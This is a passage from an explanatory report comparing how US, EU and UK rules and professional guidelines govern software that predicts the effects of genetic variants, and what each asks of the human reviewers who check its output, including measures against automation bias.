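3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, or recommends options.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

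Software can be a device even when a geneticist checks its output. Suppose a company sells a program that reads the variant file of the girl with seizures, ranks the variants and shows her geneticist the evidence for each. The geneticist can open every source and overrule the ranking. But FDA treats genetic sequences and variant files, even after filtering, as patterns from a sequencing machine. Software that analyses such patterns fails the test on input data, so the program is a device even if it passes the test on independent review. One of FDA's examples is a program that takes a patient's variant file and recommends approved treatments.

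A company generally needs FDA clearance or approval to sell a device, depending on its risk. This requirement makes sense for a program that sorts a whole genome, since no reviewer can check the millions of variants it discarded. The requirement is harder to justify for a program that lists five variants, which a curator can check one by one, but the guidance makes no exception for short lists.

According to FDA, software can take a patient's *BRCA1* status from the medical record, combine it with family history and earlier mammograms, and suggest more frequent screening without being a device. The exemption is therefore open to software that uses a laboratory's classification of a variant, but not to software that helps produce that classification from sequencing data. A program that receives a single named variant and returns a predictor score falls between these two cases, and none of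 FDA's examples covers it.

The exemption is also limited to software for professionals. A program that interprets a genome for the patient is a device, although FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some lower-risk products.

A laboratory choosing software can use FDA's account of independent review as a list of questions for the vendor. The professional should be able to find out which patients the software is for, what information it uses, how its developers built and tested it, and what is missing or unknown for this patient. The description of the data should let the professional judge whether the developers kept their test data separate from their development data, a circularity check that predictors often fail.

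One FDA example shows how demanding the review test is. A program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its label states its purpose, users and overall performance, but the program fails the test because the label does not adequately explain what information the program takes from the record, whether the development and test data were independent, or which factors most influenced the recommendation. A report line reading "REVEL 0.95, damaging" would leave the same things unexplained.

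FDA also rules out software for urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. This could affect rapid sequencing of critically ill newborns, where doctors may be waiting for a result to choose a treatment.

FDA gives automation bias as a reason for these requirements, but supports the point with a single 2004 paper on time-critical systems, published by an aerospace institute. The law firm Cooley criticises FDA for this in its commentary *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. The cited evidence is weak, but the later experiments with radiologists and doctors support the concern. FDA could have used them to set a test for developers, but it only notes that some may need to carry out usability testing, and gives no error rate that would count as a pass.

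### Tests that a US laboratory develops itself

Most US genetic tests are laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs, validates, runs and interprets itself. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services oversee these laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) of 1988, according to *A primer on regulation of laboratory-developed testing procedures*, a statement from the ACMG (Leung, Caylor and colleagues, 2025).

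FDA tried to add its own oversight with a rule of 6 May 2024 that changed the definition of diagnostic products to include those made by a laboratory (FDA, *Laboratory Developed Tests*). A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, and FDA restored the old wording on 19 September 2025. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) reports that the court found the rule exceeded the agency's authority and that FDA did not appeal. AABB and other health care organisations had opposed the rule, arguing that it would burden laboratories and stifle innovation.

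Laboratories can offer their own tests without FDA approval. But according to the law firm Haynes Boone's analysis, *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests*, this applies only to tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. A curator's own script for looking up REVEL scores fits that description. A commercial program does not become a laboratory-developed test just because a laboratory runs it, and the status of a program that several hospitals build and share is less clear.

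Under CLIA, a laboratory needs a federal certificate, qualified staff, written procedures and regular inspections. It must show that each test is accurate and precise. About twice a year it also takes part in proficiency testing, analysing anonymous samples as if they came from patients. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row for a test must stop offering it.

CLIA's requirements do not necessarily cover predictions of variant effects. CLIA requires analytical validity, which for a genetic test means finding the variants that are in the sample, but not clinical validity, which is how accurately the test identifies people who have the disease. A laboratory could detect every *MSH2* variant correctly and satisfy the analytical requirement while interpreting them with genome-wide REVEL thresholds that work poorly in that gene. CLIA also has no specific standards for molecular genetics,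 although it has them for cytogenetics, the study of chromosomes.

Two other bodies partly fill the gap. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits many if not most clinical genetics laboratories, requires evidence of clinical validity. New York State requires laboratories, including those in other states, to submit their own tests for approval before using them on its residents. But a laboratory could meet a clinical validity requirement for an epilepsy panel as a whole without testing the machine-learning predictor separately.

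In practice, the laboratory director chooses the predictor and its thresholds, and decides how to test it and when to test it again. Leung and colleagues say that a laboratory must revalidate a test when it changes any part of it, and that the amount of work depends on the size of the change. An update to the analysis software, for instance, may call for a study comparing the old and new versions. A new predictor release should count as such a change, but the director decides how many variants to compare and how many changed results are acceptable.

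Leung and colleagues want CLIA to cover clinical validity, and propose minimum performance standards for high-risk tests and a public database of validation results. These proposals would give doctors a way to compare laboratories. Some of them work for testing companies and so have an interest in keeping oversight with CLIA, but their proposals would also tighten the rules for their employers.

### FDA's recognition of ClinGen

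In December 2018, the FDA recognised the variant classifications of ClinGen's expert panels as a source of valid scientific evidence. A company seeking approval for a genetic test has to show that the variants it reports cause the disease. If a ClinGen panel has classified a variant, the company can cite that classification instead of running its own study of patients.

FDA's recognition applies to the panels' classifications of inherited variants. It does not cover the rest of ClinVar, and it is not an approval of any predictor. Because the panels use predictors as one piece of evidence, FDA accepts conclusions that rest partly on computer scores after experts have weighed them. A model trained on the panels' classifications would need its own testing.

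The recognition has little direct effect on laboratory-developed tests, because they do not go through FDA review. But it gives a curator a good reason to treat a panel's classification differently from a single laboratory's.

### The EU's diagnostics regulation

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), which has applied since May 2022, covers diagnostic tests and the software that interprets their results. It puts human genetic tests in the second-highest of four risk classes. A company selling one needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products. Older products that meet certain conditions have until the end of 2028 to comply.

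Hospitals and other health institutions can make and use their own tests without a notified body, under Article 5(5). The main conditions are:

- The institution does not transfer the test to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It works under a quality management system, and its laboratory meets the ISO 15189 standard or the equivalent national rules.
- It publishes a declaration about the test and gives the authorities information on request.
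- It reviews its experience with the test in patients and corrects any problems.
- From 31 December 2030, it has to justify why no equivalent test on the market meets its patients' needs.

In-house tests must also meet the regulation's general performance requirements. Where relevant to the test, these include clinical performance measures such as diagnostic sensitivity and likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the same quantity as the odds factor used to calibrate predictors, so European laboratories have more reason than American ones to keep calibration data. The regulation sets no minimum values for these measures in genetic tests.

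These conditions may change under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the IVDR and the rules for other medical devices. In a September 2026 guest column, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, Trevino complained that the debate had largely ignored the part on diagnostics, although the chance to influence it would end that autumn.

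### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Of these laws, the AI Act comes closest to regulating the reviewer's judgment, in Article 14. The article requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

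Awareness is a weak safeguard, since warnings hardly helped people while they were using the AI in the image-sorting experiment described earlier. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch mistakes. Its most specific rule, that at least two competent people must confirm a match, applies only to certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, not to genetic results.

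Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* gives the original dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start date | Current start date |
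|---|---|---|
| AI in products that other EU laws regulate, including diagnostic tests | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI for listed uses, such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

Software for interpreting variants would normally fall in the first row, because the IVDR is on the AI Act's list of product laws. But many laboratories may never have to apply Article 14, because a system of this type is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment, and in-house tests under Article 5(5) of the IVDR do not. A commercial variant classifier would therefore probably have to comply in 2028, while a hospital's own classifier probably would not, even if it did the same job.

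A company that has sold even one unit of a system before the start date can also keep selling the same model without meeting the new rules, unless the design changes significantly. Companies will have to work out whether retraining a predictor on newer ClinVar data is a significant change.

The European Union has also told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where the high-risk requirements can be limited because a product law already gives equal protection. The Commission could limit Article 14 on this basis.

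The Commission's proposal on medical devices would amend the AI Act's list of product laws, moving devices and diagnostics to the section where most high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not apply directly. Germany's TÜV-Verband, whose members include companies that assess medical devices, warned against such a move in a press release of 30 September, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). If the change goes through, the 2028 date could matter much less for variant software.

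Laboratories in the EU, like other organisations that use AI, already have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning their understanding of the tools and the risks. This applies whether they buy their AI tools or build them. The original wording required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they could. Under the 2026 version, they do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The new text still places a duty on organisations, although Cooley describes the duty as having shifted to the Commission and member states.

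### The UK

The UK has no general AI law with an equivalent of Article 14. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic products. In Great Britain it has worked from 2002 regulations, which predate the IVDR and which it has been revising. Northern Ireland follows the IVDR. NHS genetics laboratories generally hold accreditation to ISO 15189, the standard the EU also uses for in-house tests.

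For a curator in the UK, the most specific limits on predictions are still the ACGS's 1-point cap and its minimum of two pieces of evidence. These are professional guidelines, not law, but an inspector or second reviewer can check whether a laboratory followed them much more easily than whether it met a duty to remain aware of bias.

### What the professional bodies add

In its position statement on AI, NSGC (2026) holds genetic counsellors responsible for disclosing their use of AI, checking that information is accurate, validating clinical interpretations and ensuring that care decisions are appropriate. It also calls for rigorous validation in diverse populations.

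The statement is short, and a clinic that adopts it would need to write its own definitions of disclosure and verification. A counsellor who uses a chatbot to draft a letter clearly has something to disclose, but it is less clear whether the counsellor should disclose that an older model such as REVEL contributed to a laboratory's classification. Verification could mean checking the variant's name in ClinVar or reading every cited paper, which can take an hour.

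The ACMG says little about AI specifically. Leung and colleagues describe it as a way to sort and process data in the laboratory, with validation of its accuracy and oversight by board-certified professionals. They do not say how much validation is enough or what the professional should look at. The ACMG's classification rules control predictors much more effectively, because they limit how much a prediction can count. The 2026 statement on uncertain variants deals mainly with which results to report.

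The College of American Pathologists (CAP) wants local pathologists to evaluate how well an AI system performs. In a statement submitted to Congress in February, it said, "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses" (CAP Today, 2026). Local evaluation is sound advice for variant predictors too, because their performance differs so much between genes.

The College of American Pathologists announced the current edition of its accreditation checklists, which inspectors use, in *CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront* (2025). In the podcast interview *Essential Checklist Updates for Laboratory Accreditation*, the College's guest explains that the new edition includes a disclaimer about AI because AI is spreading so quickly. For a variant-effect predictor, the existing requirement to document a test's clinical validity probably matters more, because an inspector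 can ask to see the data.

### Comparing what reviewers have to do

The table compares the tasks that each text gives to the people who review a result, and what it leaves undefined.

| Text | The reviewer's task | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's decision-support guidance | Review the basis for a recommendation and rely mainly on their own judgment | How thorough the review has to be, and how many errors a reviewer may miss |
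| CLIA | Meet the qualifications for the job, follow written procedures and pass regular competency checks | Whether the checks include judging predictions |
| CAP's accreditation rules and statement | Document clinical validity and evaluate AI locally | How accurate a predictor must be |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Understand the system, stay aware of automation bias and override the output when necessary | How a laboratory would show that its reviewers do this |
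| NSGC's position | Disclose AI use, verify information and validate interpretations | Which tools count as AI, and what counts as verification |
| ACGS guidelines | Count a prediction for at most 1 point and normally require a second piece of evidence | How often reviewers should catch a misleading prediction |

The texts also differ in who has to act. FDA's guidance and most of Article 14 address the software's developer, who has to make review possible, but they don't ensure that the review takes place. The other four address laboratories or professionals, but only the ACGS guidelines set a numerical limit on how much a reviewer may rely on a prediction.

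A curator could satisfy nearly all of these texts and still accept a wrong evidence code, such as one based on a family with a different variant. The software could show its source, as FDA recommends, and the curator could know about automation bias, disclose the use of AI and open the paper, but not notice that the variants differ. The classification would then be wrong even though every step was recorded.

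Regulators can set measurable standards for laboratory work. Under CLIA, for example, repeated failure in proficiency testing has a fixed consequence. A similar programme could send every laboratory the same AI drafts with planted errors, instead of leaving each laboratory to test its own curators. The programme would first need an agreed pass mark, which would be hard to choose without published figures on how often curators miss such errors.
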